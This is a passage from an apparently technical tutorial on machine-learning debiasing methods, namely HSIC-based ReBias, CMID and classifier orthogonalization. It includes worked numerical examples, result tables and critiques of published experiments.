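4. Multiply K and the centred L entry by entry, add up the products and divide by n². This gives HSIC = tr(KHLH)/n².

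Suppose there are four equally common kinds of photograph, A to D. The main network's scores for them are −1, 0, 0 and 1, and the biased network's scores are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The covariance is zero, although the main network's score completely determines the biased network's. With σ = 1, the matrices are:

| | K: A | B | C | D | Centred L: A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
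| B | 0.61 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| C | 0.61 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| D | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

The centred L is positive where the biased network gives two photographs the same score and negative where it doesn't. The entries of K add up to 6.27 in the positive positions and 4.85 in the negative ones, a difference of 1.42. Each entry in L has a size of 0.197 before rounding. Multiplying the difference by this size gives 0.279, and dividing by 16 gives an HSIC of 0.017. So photographs that get similar scores from one network tend to get similar scores from the other. If the main network's scores were instead −1, −1, 1 and 1 and the biased network's were 0, 1, 0 and 1, every combination of the two networks' scores would be equally common and the HSIC would be exactly zero.

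The kernel determines which kinds of dependence HSIC can detect. With the ordinary dot product as the kernel, HSIC reduces to the sum of squared covariances between the two sets of outputs, as *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) notes. This version would be zero in the four-photograph example. *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) notes that it can detect only linear relationships. With RBF kernels, HSIC is zero if and only if the two outputs are independent.

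HSIC is also easier to estimate than mutual information. According to *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024), the typical error of an estimate from n examples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the kernel is bounded. The simple formula gives a slightly biased estimate because it compares every example with itself. Kerrigan shows in *Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* that this bias is of order 1/n and that leaving out the self-comparisons removes it. ReBias uses an unbiased estimator of this kind.

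HSIC has the weakness of depending on the scale of the outputs. If the main network in the example divided all its scores by ten, its similarities would all be close to 1 and the HSIC would fall by a factor of nearly 5,000, although the dependence would be just as strong. A network could in principle lower its penalty this way without becoming less biased. Ordinary training discourages small scores because it rewards confident correct answers. Setting σ from the typical size of the outputs should also help. Bahng's group used the median to do this in their ImageNet experiment, but fixed σ at 1 for the digits.

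### The two networks chase each other

It isn't enough for the main network to be independent of one particular biased network. Many networks can detect colour, and the main network might avoid imitating one of them while still imitating another. ReBias therefore penalizes dependence on whichever network in G is hardest to escape. In the form that *Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives, the objective is

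min over f, max over g in G: L(f) − L(g) + λ HSIC(f, g)

where L is the ordinary classification loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For each batch of training images, the method makes two updates:

1. Update f to reduce L(f) + λ HSIC(f, g). The main network tries to classify correctly while becoming less dependent on the biased one.
2. Update g to reduce L(g) − λ_g HSIC(f, g), where λ_g is a second strength setting. The biased network also tries to classify correctly, but it tries to become more dependent on the main one.

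The textbook describes this as a pursuit in which f moves away and g follows. The restricted architecture limits how far g can follow, so f should eventually learn a rule that no network in G can represent. Training uses only images and class labels, and only the main network, f, is used at test time.

However, f can leave G and still use the bias feature. For example, a network that classifies most images by colour and the rest by shape is outside G, because no 1×1 network can reproduce its outputs on the second group. The HSIC term has to reduce any remaining reliance on the bias feature.

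### What the lemma proves

Bahng's group justify the penalty with a lemma about a simple case. Suppose both predictors are linear, with f(x) = Ax + a and g(x) = Bx + b (here B is a matrix of weights), and suppose that the inputs follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ. The covariance between the two outputs is AΣBᵀ. For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance is equivalent to independence, so

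f(X) and g(X) are independent if and only if AΣBᵀ = 0

If each predictor has a single output with weight vectors w and v, the condition is wᵀΣv = 0. When Σ is the identity matrix, this means w and v are orthogonal. Bahng's group therefore think of independence as f and g having "orthogonal invariances", meaning each is unaffected by what the other responds to.

The word "orthogonal" can mislead when inputs are correlated, because a predictor that is independent of the biased model g can still use the bias feature. Suppose the core feature c and the bias feature b both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and g outputs b. A linear predictor that is independent of g must be a multiple of c − 0.8b. It gives b a negative weight to cancel the part of c that is correlated with b, so changing only the background of a picture would change the predictor's score. This is the usual case, since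 the core and bias features are correlated by definition in biased training data.

The lemma does not cover the networks that ReBias trains, which are nonlinear and take inputs that are far from normally distributed. Independence and invariance are not equivalent for such networks, as the earlier example of two coin flips shows. If g outputs the bias coin and f outputs whether the two coins match, their outputs are independent, but turning over the bias coin always reverses f's output.

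### Results on coloured digits

Bahng's group built Biased MNIST by adding coloured backgrounds to MNIST's handwritten digits. Each of the ten digits has its own colour, which appears behind it with probability ρ. Otherwise, the background is one of the other nine colours. At ρ = 99.9%, only about 60 of the 60,000 training images are bias-conflicting. The unbiased test images have random background colours.

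The ReBias paper compares its method with three others. HEX is the texture method described above. RUBi, which comes from research on answering questions about images, reduces the loss on examples that a biased model can already answer and increases it on the others. LearnedMixin, which comes from language research, trains the main model in an ensemble with a biased one. The table gives accuracy on the unbiased test images.

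| Match rate in training (ρ) | Vanilla | HEX | LearnedMixin | RUBi | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10.4% | 10.8% | 12.1% | 13.7% | 22.7% |
| 99.7% | 33.4% | 16.6% | 50.2% | 43.0% | 64.2% |
| 99.5% | 72.1% | 19.7% | 78.2% | 90.4% | 76.0% |
| 99.0% | 89.1% | 24.7% | 88.3% | 93.6% | 88.1% |
| Average | 51.2% | 18.0% | 57.2% | 60.2% | 62.7% |

ReBias has the best average, but only because of its results in the two most extreme settings. At 99.5%, RUBi beats ReBias by more than 14 points, and at 99.0%, ReBias does slightly worse than a vanilla model. HEX does badly in almost every setting, probably because its texture layer counts neighbouring shades of grey and the bias here is colour.

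On biased test images, where colour still goes with digit, ReBias and the vanilla model both reach 100% accuracy at every level of bias. LearnedMixin scores 2.9% in the most extreme setting, well below the 10% expected from guessing. It seems to have overcorrected by learning to avoid whichever digit the colour suggests, so its predictions still depend on colour.

Chakraborty and Das reran the experiment with the original code and averaged three runs, as Bahng's group had done. The next table compares their unbiased accuracies with the published ones.

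| ρ | Vanilla: published | Rerun | RUBi: published | Rerun | ReBias: published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10.4% | 10.2% | 13.7% | 10.4% | 22.7% | 21.1% |
| 99.7% | 33.4% | 48.6% | 43.0% | 35.5% | 64.2% | 62.0% |
| 99.5% | 72.1% | 73.0% | 90.4% | 65.8% | 76.0% | 75.8% |
| 99.0% | 89.1% | 88.1% | 93.6% | 84.4% | 88.1% | 87.6% |

The new ReBias figures were similar to the earlier ones. The vanilla model did much better than before at the 99.7% level, which cut ReBias's advantage there from 31 points to 13. RUBi lost its lead and fell below the vanilla model at the last three levels. With so few bias-conflicting images in training, comparisons between methods can apparently change a lot from one set of runs to the next.

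The rerun also tested weaker biases, with match rates of 98%, 95%, 90% and 85%. The vanilla model beat ReBias at every rate, though never by more than about a third of a percentage point. At the 98% match rate, the vanilla model already scored 93.6%, which left little room for improvement. Chakraborty and Das suspect that the dataset is too simple to show whether ReBias is useful only under extreme bias.

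### Results on photographs and videos

To test for texture bias, Bahng's group used photographs from nine ImageNet classes. They had no test set with textures assigned at random, so they instead grouped the test images into nine clusters by texture, using features from a network's early layers, and averaged accuracy over the clusters so that common textures would not dominate the result. They also tested on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that earlier networks had misclassified, often because of misleading backgrounds.

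| Model | Ordinary test images | Texture-cluster average | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla ResNet18 | 90.8% | 88.8% | 24.9% |
| BagNet18 alone | 67.7% | 65.9% | 18.8% |
| ReBias | 91.9% | 90.5% | 29.6% |

ReBias does better than the vanilla model on all three measures, including the ordinary test images. The texture-cluster average is weak evidence, though. If averaging over clusters removed the link between texture and class, a network that relied on texture should score far lower on this measure than on ordinary images, but BagNet18 loses only 1.8 points. Either the clusters leave most of the link intact, or BagNet18 recognizes much more than texture, which would violate the precision condition. The gain of 4.7 points on ImageNet-A is more convincing because those images were difficult for reasons unrelated to the clustering.

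Chakraborty and Das could not reproduce the ImageNet results. Their graphics card could only fit batches of 16 images instead of 128, and after the first pass through the data the updates grew out of control and training broke down. Adding up the updates from eight small batches before changing the weights did not help. Bahng's group confirmed to them that HSIC needs large batches. HSIC compares pairs of images within a batch, so splitting a batch of 128 into eight batches of 16 reduces the number of pairs from 8,128 to 960. The failed rerun therefore doesn't refute the published result, but it shows that the method is sensitive to hardware. Something else may also have differed, since even their vanilla model scored only 5.9% on ImageNet-A, against the published 24.9%.

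The video experiment has a better test set. Bahng's group trained on Kinetics, a collection of clips in which objects and scenery often reveal the action, as a swimming pool does for swimming. They tested on Mimetics, in which people mime actions without the usual objects and surroundings.

| Model | Kinetics | Mimetics |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla 3D ResNet18 | 54.5% | 18.9% |
| 2D ResNet18 alone | 50.7% | 18.4% |
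| LearnedMixin | 12.3% | 11.4% |
| RUBi | 22.4% | 13.4% |
| ReBias | 55.8% | 22.4% |

The vanilla 3D network is barely more accurate on Mimetics than a network given single frames, which suggests that it learned little about motion. ReBias improves accuracy on Mimetics by a modest 3.5 points without reducing it on Kinetics, but the model still misclassifies most mimed actions.

The other two methods did so badly on Kinetics itself that their Mimetics scores are weak evidence of how well they debias. Bahng's group had to adapt both methods to images and video, and Chakraborty and Das found that the released code for LearnedMixin doesn't use the ensemble that defines the original method. A better adaptation might have scored much higher.

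### Why an impossible target can still help

ReBias's penalty doesn't use the true label, so its target is marginal independence. With ten classes and a match rate of 99.9%, a classifier whose answers are independent of background colour can get at most 10.1% of the training digits right, by the same reasoning that gave the 55% ceiling for two classes. ReBias and the 1×1 network both score 100% on digits whose colours follow the same pattern, so they give the same answers on those images and are about as dependent as they could be.

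The penalty does not force independence because it is only one term in the training loss. With RBF kernels, HSIC is at most 1, so the penalty is at most λ. A classifier independent of colour would do little better than guess among ten digits, giving a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3. Unless λ is larger than that, fitting the labels gives a lower total loss, even with the full penalty.

Many networks fit the training data well, and a penalty of this kind can still affect which one training arrives at. For example, when a 7 appears on the background colour that usually goes with 3s, the biased network gives it much the same scores as the 3s and very different scores from the other 7s. The main network can lower its HSIC by treating the image like the other 7s, which also lowers the classification loss. The penalty and the loss therefore push in the same direction on bias-conflicting images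 like this one, but they conflict on bias-aligned images, where the loss outweighs the penalty.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, and it fits the results on digits. The penalty helps most when bias-conflicting images are so rare that they have little effect on the loss. Once they make up 1% or more of the training set, the network can learn about shape from the loss alone, and the penalty mostly interferes with learning.

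A marginal penalty becomes harmful when it is strong enough to enforce independence. Veitch and colleagues trained text classifiers with penalties based on maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel-based distance between distributions closely related to HSIC. A strong marginal penalty made predictions more stable when the bias feature changed, even on data where the label causes the input and theory calls for conditional independence, but accuracy on ordinary test data became very low. In one comparison, 1.4% of predictions flipped with a penalty on conditional dependence, compared with 2.8% in the best result with a marginal penalty.

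## CMID: conditional independence from a simple model

ReBias penalizes marginal dependence, so its penalty conflicts with accuracy on most of the training data. Conditional mutual information debiasing (CMID) penalizes dependence only among examples that share a true label, and a perfect classifier has no such dependence. Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2024) introduced the method in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*. They first train a deliberately simple model on the ordinary task, expecting it to learn mostly the bias feature. They then train a larger model with a penalty on any dependence between the two models' predictions that the label doesn't explain. The simple model stays fixed, so the two networks don't keep adapting to each other as they do in ReBias. The method needs no bias labels, but it assumes that bias features are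 simple.

### The case for conditioning on the label

Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, had already argued for a conditional criterion in adversarial debiasing, a different family of methods. In these methods, a second network is trained to predict the bias feature from the main network's internal features, and the main network is trained to make that prediction fail. Most of them aim for marginal independence from the bias feature.

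Reimers's group considered data in which one signal in the image determines the label, and the bias feature B correlates with that signal in the training set but not in deployment. One of their examples is a car camera that has to recognize the risk of aquaplaning. Photographing cars at risk of aquaplaning is dangerous on ordinary roads, so engineers do it at a special facility, and the scenery therefore predicts the label in the training images. For the linear case, they proved that the best classifier is independent of B given the label but not overall, like the perfect predictor in the bird example.

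To test this, they made tiny images of crosses and squares. In the training set, every cross was green and every square was violet, with slight variations in shade. They tried three measures of dependence, each in a marginal and a conditional version. One of these, maximum correlation, is the highest correlation between any function of the network's output and any function of the bias feature. The table gives accuracy at recognizing the shape when colour no longer matched it. A vanilla model scored 81.9%.

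| Penalty | Marginal version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 58.3% | 84.0% |
| HSIC | 74.4% | 84.6% |
| Maximum correlation | 75.7% | 85.4% |

All three marginal penalties did worse than no penalty. The effects were smaller on photographs of cats and dogs, with fur colour as the bias feature. When 10% of the dogs were dark and 10% of the cats were light, the vanilla model scored 80.0%, marginal HSIC 75.9% and conditional HSIC 80.1%. Conditional HSIC beat marginal HSIC at every level of bias, but it never beat the vanilla model by more than 1.8 points. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that marginal penalties do harm than that conditional ones help.

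When every dog was light and every cat was dark, conditional HSIC scored 61.5%, slightly below the vanilla model's 62.7%. The method recorded fur colour only as light or dark, so the bias feature didn't vary within a class and there was no conditional dependence to penalize.

Reimers's group lists two further limitations. Someone must know the bias feature and record its value for every training image. Conditional dependence is also harder to estimate reliably than marginal dependence from the small batches used in training.

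### Conditional mutual information

CMID avoids the need for bias labels by using the simple model's prediction in place of B. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero only if the two are independent. Conditional mutual information does the same within each true label and averages the results. With f for the larger model's prediction and g for the simple model's, the definition is

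I(f; g | Y) = Σ_y P(y) Σ_{a,b} P(a, b | y) log [ P(a, b | y) / (P(a | y) P(b | y)) ]

where a and b run over the possible predictions of f and g. The fraction compares how often a pair of predictions occurs with how often it would occur if the two models were independent within the class.

Suppose the simple model is right on 80 of 100 waterbirds. Two larger classifiers are each right on 90 of them:

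| | Simple model right | Simple model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier right | 78 | 12 |
| First classifier wrong | 2 | 8 |
| Second classifier right | 72 | 18 |
| Second classifier wrong | 8 | 2 |

The second classifier is right 90% of the time in both columns, so every fraction in the formula equals 1 and the sum is zero. The first is right on 97.5% of the birds that the simple model gets right, but on only 60% of the others. With natural logarithms, its sum is

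0.78 log(0.78/0.72) + 0.02 log(0.02/0.08) + 0.12 log(0.12/0.18) + 0.08 log(0.08/0.02) ≈ 0.097

If the results for 100 landbirds mirror these, the average over both classes is also 0.097.

Ordinary mutual information with the simple model is 0.120 for the second classifier and 0.193 for a perfect one, because a perfect classifier agrees with the simple model more often. A marginal penalty would therefore favor the less accurate second classifier, while the conditional penalty is zero for both.

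### Training the larger model

The larger model minimizes

average classification loss + λ Î(f; g | Y)

where Î is an estimate of the conditional mutual information from the current batch and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Counting predictions, as in the table, gives the network no gradient to learn from. Vasudeva's group therefore replace each yes-or-no prediction with a soft version:

1 / (1 + e^(−T(p − 0.5)))

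Here p is the model's probability for the first class, and T controls how sharp the function is. The paper sets T to 12.5, so a probability of 0.9 counts as 0.993 of a "yes" and a probability of 0.6 as 0.78. All the probabilities in the formula come from averaging these soft counts, and the products of the two models' soft counts, within each class. In a test on coloured digits, the penalty also reduced the exact conditional mutual information during training, whereas ordinary training increased it.

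The penalty's weight, λ, increases during training. On Waterbirds, it starts at 20 and exceeds 500 by the end of 100 epochs. Such a large weight on a marginal penalty would severely harm the classifier, but the conditional penalty is zero for a perfect classifier, whatever the weight.

This property also creates a weakness. A network that classifies every training image correctly gives the same answer throughout each class, so its conditional mutual information with any other model is zero, even if it recognizes most of the birds by their backgrounds. The soft counts still slightly penalize differences in confidence, but CMID probably has most of its effect before the network fits the training data. A similar problem arises when the simple model makes no errors. On a synthetic dataset where this happened, Vasudeva's group had to start λ at 3,000 because the estimated dependence was so small.

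Mutual information may not be the best measure for this purpose. *Controlling Dependence in Implicit Generative Models via Spread Mutual Information* (2026) compares several penalties on conditional dependence between a network's internal features and the background in Waterbirds. HSIC and adversarial training both gave higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's own estimator of mutual information, even though a small nonlinear network could recover more background information from the features they produced.

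### Are bias features simple?

Vasudeva's group define bias features as simple features that correlate reasonably well with the label. A feature is simple if a simple model can learn it well. A simple model is much smaller than the usual networks for the task and cannot fit the training data closely, so what counts as simple depends on the task. The simple model is linear for coloured digits and a shallow convolutional network (CNN) for Waterbirds.

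They tested the assumption by training the simple models on each feature separately. For Waterbirds, they used background scenes without birds and birds cut out of their backgrounds. The table gives test accuracy.

| Dataset | Simple model, bias feature | Simple model, core feature | Usual network, core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 100% | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Waterbirds | 78.4% | 60.4% | 96.2% |

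Next, they trained the simple models on the actual tasks. The shallow CNN scored 93.3% on the Waterbirds training set but 54.9% on test data with balanced backgrounds. A model that used only the background would score about 95% and 50%, so the result fits the assumption. The result isn't conclusive, since a network that had memorized training images without learning anything general would also score about 50% on the test. The coloured digits give clearer evidence because their test set reversed the link between colour and label. The linear model scored 10.7% on it, far below chance, which shows that the model relied on colour.

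Other work supports part of the assumption. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that a network learns a strong bias feature faster than the core feature early in training. In *Complexity Matters* (2024), networks learned the core feature later when the bias feature was simpler. But a bias feature nearly as complex as the core feature still reduced performance, so a bias feature doesn't have to be simple to be harmful.

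Marty and colleagues built a bias feature that was harder to learn than the core one. They added watermarks to images of handwritten digits, and a network could use the watermarks only by memorizing many random patterns. Networks trained on moderate amounts of data relied on the digit's shape, but with more data they switched to the watermarks, which predicted the training labels better. A simple model would probably not learn such watermarks, and CMID would then not discourage the larger model from using them.

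### Choosing the simple model

The simple model must be able to learn the bias feature but not much else. On Waterbirds, Vasudeva's group compared a linear model, the shallow CNN, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 (the final classifier's architecture), and the shallow CNN worked best. They explain that a linear model is too simple to recognize backgrounds, while the ResNets also learn something about the birds, so the penalty discourages the final classifier from using the birds too. Even the ResNets gave much better worst-group accuracy than standard training, presumably because they still relied more on the background. On coloured digits, a linear model likewise worked better than a small neural network.

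CMID's rule of thumb is to use a linear model as the simple model for a shallow final network, a shallow CNN for a deep image network, and a small network for a large language model such as BERT. An experiment on texture bias departed from this rule. Its simple model was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, the same as the final model, because that network was already known to favour texture. This choice relied on outside knowledge of the bias, as ReBias does.

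### A theorem for normally distributed features

Vasudeva et al. prove that the penalty works in a simple setting. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of the d core features is normally distributed with mean yμ₁ and standard deviation σ₁. The single bias feature has mean aμ₂ and standard deviation σ₂, where a equals y with probability η > 1/2 and −y otherwise. The features are independent given the label. Within a class, the bias feature has mean yμ₂′, where μ₂′ = (2η − 1)μ₂, and variance σ₂′² = σ₂² + μ₂² − μ₂′².

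Both models are linear and minimize squared error, but the simple one may use only one feature. It picks the bias feature if that feature has the higher ratio of signal to noise:

μ₂′/σ₂′ > μ₁/σ₁

The larger model must then keep its conditional mutual information with the simple one at or below ½ log(1 + c²), where a smaller c means a stricter limit. Let w be the weight on each core feature and v the weight on the bias feature. The theorem has two cases:

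- If μ₁σ₂′²/(μ₂′σ₁σ₂) > 1/(c√d), the unconstrained solution already meets the limit, and w/v = μ₁σ₂′²/(μ₂′σ₁²).
- Otherwise, the constraint raises the relative weight of the core features to |w|/|v| = σ₂/(c√d σ₁).

Suppose there is one core feature, μ₁ = μ₂ = 1, σ₁ = 1, σ₂ = 0.2, and the bias feature matches the label 95% of the time. Without the constraint, the bias feature gets 3.9 times as much weight as the core feature. With c = 0.1, the core feature gets twice as much weight as the bias feature, and with c = 0.01 it gets 20 times as much. As c approaches zero, so does the weight on the bias feature.

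The proof treats the bias feature as normally distributed within each class, although it is a mixture of two normal distributions whenever η is below 1. The main conclusion still holds because the exact conditional mutual information is at least as large as the value in the proof, so limiting the exact value would restrict the bias feature at least as tightly. The more important condition is that the simple model picks the bias feature. If a core feature had the higher signal-to-noise ratio, the same penalty would push the larger model away from that feature.

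### Results on groups that do badly

The next table gives worst-group accuracy on four standard datasets. JTT ("just train twice") trains one network and then trains another with extra weight on the examples that the first got wrong. Group DRO is the only method here that uses bias labels in training.

| Dataset | Vanilla | JTT | CMID | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 84.3% | 91.4% |
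| CelebA (blond hair) | 47.2% | 81.1% | 75.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 71.5% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 74.8% | 69.9% |

CMID beats vanilla training on all four datasets but beats JTT only on CivilComments, where it also beats Group DRO. It lowers average accuracy from 97.3% to 88.6% on Waterbirds and from 92.6% to 84.2% on CivilComments. CMID also helped much less when the final model was a vision transformer, raising worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only from 67.3% to 70.1%.

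### Results when conditions change

Vasudeva's group also tested CMID on data that differ from the training set as a whole:

| Test data | Vanilla | JTT | CMID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with the colour link reversed | 16.4% | 64.6% | 68.9% |
| Digits with colour and patch links reversed | 14.0% | 56.2% | 59.4% |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 66.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| Incomes with the demographic link reversed | 31.1% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
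| ImageNet-A photographs | 32.6% | 30.7% | 35.5% |

The digit results are strong given that the best possible score is 75%, because 25% of the labels in those datasets are deliberately wrong. The second row is a harder test because the position of a small patch also predicts the label in training, so the classifier has to ignore two bias features. Group DRO scored only 14.1% there even though it had group labels.

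The hospital results are less certain. Accuracy varied so much between runs that Vasudeva's group trained CMID and JTT with eight random seeds and reported results from three of them, picked at random. The standard deviations are 6 to 8 points, so the results don't show which method is more accurate.

On a ten-class version of coloured digits where colour matched digit 95% of the time in training, ReBias scored 97.0%, CMID 87.1% and HEX 74.6%. Vasudeva et al. attribute ReBias's higher score to its focus on colour and texture. A network designed to detect a known bias is apparently a better reference than a generic simple one.

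The income data are also a fairness test, because the bias feature combines race and sex. A second fairness test involved predicting people's occupations from short biographies. For each occupation, the researchers measured how strongly its predictions correlated with predictions of gender, and compared these values with the occupation's share of women. The rank correlation between the two was 0.66 for the vanilla model and 0.38 for CMID, while accuracy rose from 95% to 96%. Both of CMID's models were linear here, so the improvement can't have come from a difference in complexity between them.

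### Bias labels in model selection

CMID trains without bias labels, but most of these experiments used bias labels or other outside information to choose settings. For the four datasets in the worst-group table, Vasudeva's group tried several learning rates and penalty strengths and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Computing that accuracy requires a bias label for every validation example. For the income data, they built a small validation set with equal numbers from each combination of race and sex, and kept the model whose training and validation accuracies were closest.

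For the tissue images, they chose the model by its average accuracy at a hospital that was in neither the training nor the test set. This needs no bias labels, but it does need data from a different setting. In the texture experiment, they kept the model that relied most on shape, measured on images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. The results therefore show what CMID can achieve when its users have some way to check for the bias.

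### When the bias feature is not simpler

Vasudeva's group concede that CMID is not very effective on CelebA. To find out why, they trained a shallow CNN on equal numbers of photographs from each combination of hair colour and gender. It predicted gender with 88.3% accuracy and hair colour with 84.3%. This 4-point gap is much smaller than the 18-point gap between background and bird type in Waterbirds. A simple model trained on the hair task can therefore learn a lot about hair, and the penalty then discourages the larger model from using that information.

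CMID raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 28 points over the vanilla model, compared with 12 points on Waterbirds. It was "not very effective" on CelebA only in comparison with other methods. The simple model probably still used gender to some extent, so the penalty helped somewhat, as it did with the ResNets on Waterbirds.

A broader objection is that a preference for simplicity can make classifiers more robust. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) fine-tuned CLIP models, image networks pretrained to match pictures with captions. They strengthened or weakened the networks' simplicity bias by smoothing their activation functions or rescaling some of their layers. With a stronger bias, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 90.2% to 92.3% on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs for a standard ten-class task. A ResNet-101's F1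 score, which combines precision and recall, also rose from 27.5 to 30.9 on photographs of wild animals from unfamiliar camera locations.

There were exceptions. The ResNet-50's score on the unfamiliar animal photographs fell from 27.4 to 27.0 at the setting with the best average over familiar and unfamiliar locations. A vision transformer had its best average on the animal photographs with a weaker simplicity bias. But *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports a similar benefit from simplicity. Penalizing complex functions improved fine-tuned CLIP models on ImageNet and all five test sets with shifted data.

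These findings don't contradict CMID's results, because the tests differ. Chang's group measured simplicity by how much more a network responds to coarse patterns in an image than to fine detail, not by what a small network can learn. CIFAR-10.1 also wasn't built around a simple feature that stops predicting the label, as the background does in Waterbirds. But the findings do show that a shift in the data alone is not a reason to penalize simple features, which may be the reliable ones.

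Teney, Jiang and colleagues (*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, 2025) found a similar split when they let networks learn their own activation functions. On standard image classification, the learned functions barely improved accuracy, which suggests that the usual simplicity bias is close to optimal for those tasks. On data with a misleading shortcut, different learned functions could lead a network to use different features of the image. Vasudeva's group also accept that some simple, predictive features are relevant to the task, and that no learning rule suits every kind of shift.

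## Classifier orthogonalization: subtracting the biased model's prediction

Classifier orthogonalization needs no debiased training, unlike HEX, controllable feature whitening, ReBias and CMID, which train all or part of a new network to avoid what the biased model uses. Xu and colleagues take a classifier trained in the ordinary way and divide its predicted probabilities by those of the biased model. This is equivalent to subtracting log-probabilities, and it leaves the evidence for each class that the biased model doesn't account for. Like CMID, the method aims at conditional independence, but it relies on strong assumptions about how the data arose.

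### Splitting the input into two variables

The method starts from an idealized picture of the data. Let X be the input and Y the label. Two variables Z₁ and Z₂ are orthogonal random variables if they meet two conditions:

- There is a smooth one-to-one mapping between pairs (Z₁, Z₂) and inputs X, and its inverse is also smooth. Together, the two variables therefore reconstruct the input exactly.
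- Z₁ and Z₂ are independent given Y.

In the bird example, Z₁ is the background and Z₂ is the bird. They meet the second condition if whoever made the pictures chose each background based only on the label.

The biased model, which Xu and colleagues call the principal classifier, computes P(Y | Z₁). The "full" classifier computes P(Y | X) from the whole input. The method aims for an "orthogonal" classifier that computes P(Y | Z₂). Z₂ adds the most information about the label among all features that are conditionally independent of Z₁, so the orthogonal classifier loses no more of that information than conditional independence requires.

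Z₂ does not have to be identified, because the calculation uses only the outputs of the other two classifiers. Many different variables can serve as Z₂ for a given Z₁, but under some smoothness conditions they all lead to the same orthogonal classifier. A suitable Z₂ may also not exist. Xu's group show how to construct one for each class separately, but a single Z₂ that works for all classes requires a further condition.

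### Dividing out the biased model

Write w_x(i) for the full classifier's probability of class i, w₁(i) for the biased model's, and P(i) for the share of class i in the data. The derivation has five steps:

1. By Bayes' rule, the full classifier's probabilities reveal how much more common the input x is in class i than in class j: P(x | i) / P(x | j) = [w_x(i) / w_x(j)] × [P(j) / P(i)].
2. The biased model's probabilities do the same for z₁: P(z₁ | i) / P(z₁ | j) = [w₁(i) / w₁(j)] × [P(j) / P(i)].
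3. Because Z₁ and Z₂ are independent given the label, P(x | i) = P(z₁ | i) × P(z₂ | i) × J. The factor J accounts for the change of variables and is the same for every class, since the mapping is the same.
4. Dividing the ratio in step 1 by the ratio in step 2 cancels J, the class shares and everything to do with z₁. This leaves P(z₂ | i) / P(z₂ | j) = [w_x(i) / w_x(j)] / [w₁(i) / w₁(j)].
5. Bayes' rule turns this ratio back into a probability:

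w₂(i) = P(i) w_x(i)/w₁(i) / Σ_j P(j) w_x(j)/w₁(j)

Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, the full classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.97, and the biased model gives it 0.90. The quotients are 0.97/0.90 = 1.078 for "waterbird" and 0.03/0.10 = 0.3 for "landbird". Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.78 based on the bird alone, because the background accounted for much of the full classifier's confidence.

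The same bird over land should give the same answer, and it does:

| Photograph | Full classifier | Biased model | Orthogonal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird over water | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Same bird over land | 0.285 | 0.10 | 0.78 |

The full classifier would label the second photograph a landbird. Dividing by the biased model's probabilities corrects this error, because the full classifier assigned "landbird" a lower probability than the biased model did from the background alone.

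The formula fails if the biased model gives any class a probability of exactly zero. The theory therefore assumes that the classes overlap, meaning that every input could have come from any of them.

### When the subtraction fails

The method works only if the full classifier uses the core feature. If it has learned only the background, it gives the first photograph 0.90, as the biased model does. Both quotients are then 1, and the formula returns the class share, here 0.5, for every photograph. This output is independent of the biased model but useless for classification. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that simplicity bias can cause this, and suggest training the full classifier with methods that counteract that bias.

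How serious the problem is depends on the data. Kirichenko and colleagues found that vanilla models learn to recognize the birds in Waterbirds, so the subtraction leaves something to recover. On Bahng's digits with a 99.9% match rate between colour and digit, the vanilla model scored about as well as guessing once the two no longer matched, so the subtraction would probably leave very little.

The formula also goes wrong if the two variables are dependent given the label. Suppose the background points to the right class in 90% of pictures and the bird's shape does so in 80%. If the errors are independent within each class, both clues mislead in 2% of pictures, and the division correctly leaves 0.80 for a bird shaped like a waterbird. Now suppose the errors tend to coincide, so that both clues mislead in 8% of pictures:

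| Background | Shape | Full classifier | After division | Correct value for shape alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Waterbird | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Land | Waterbird | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The result depends on the background again, but in the opposite direction, since the same shape gets a higher "waterbird" score over land. Both values are also too close to one half. The full classifier here is exactly right about the data, so better training wouldn't help.

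Finally, both classifiers must be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the examples to which they give a probability of 0.90 belong to the class. If an overconfident biased model gave the first photograph 0.99 instead of 0.90, the division would leave 0.25 and make the right answer wrong. If an underconfident one gave it 0.60, the division would leave 0.96, which is hardly a correction. The correction also has little effect if the full classifier is overconfident. If the full classifier gave 0.999, dividing by the biased model's 0.90 would still leave 0.99.

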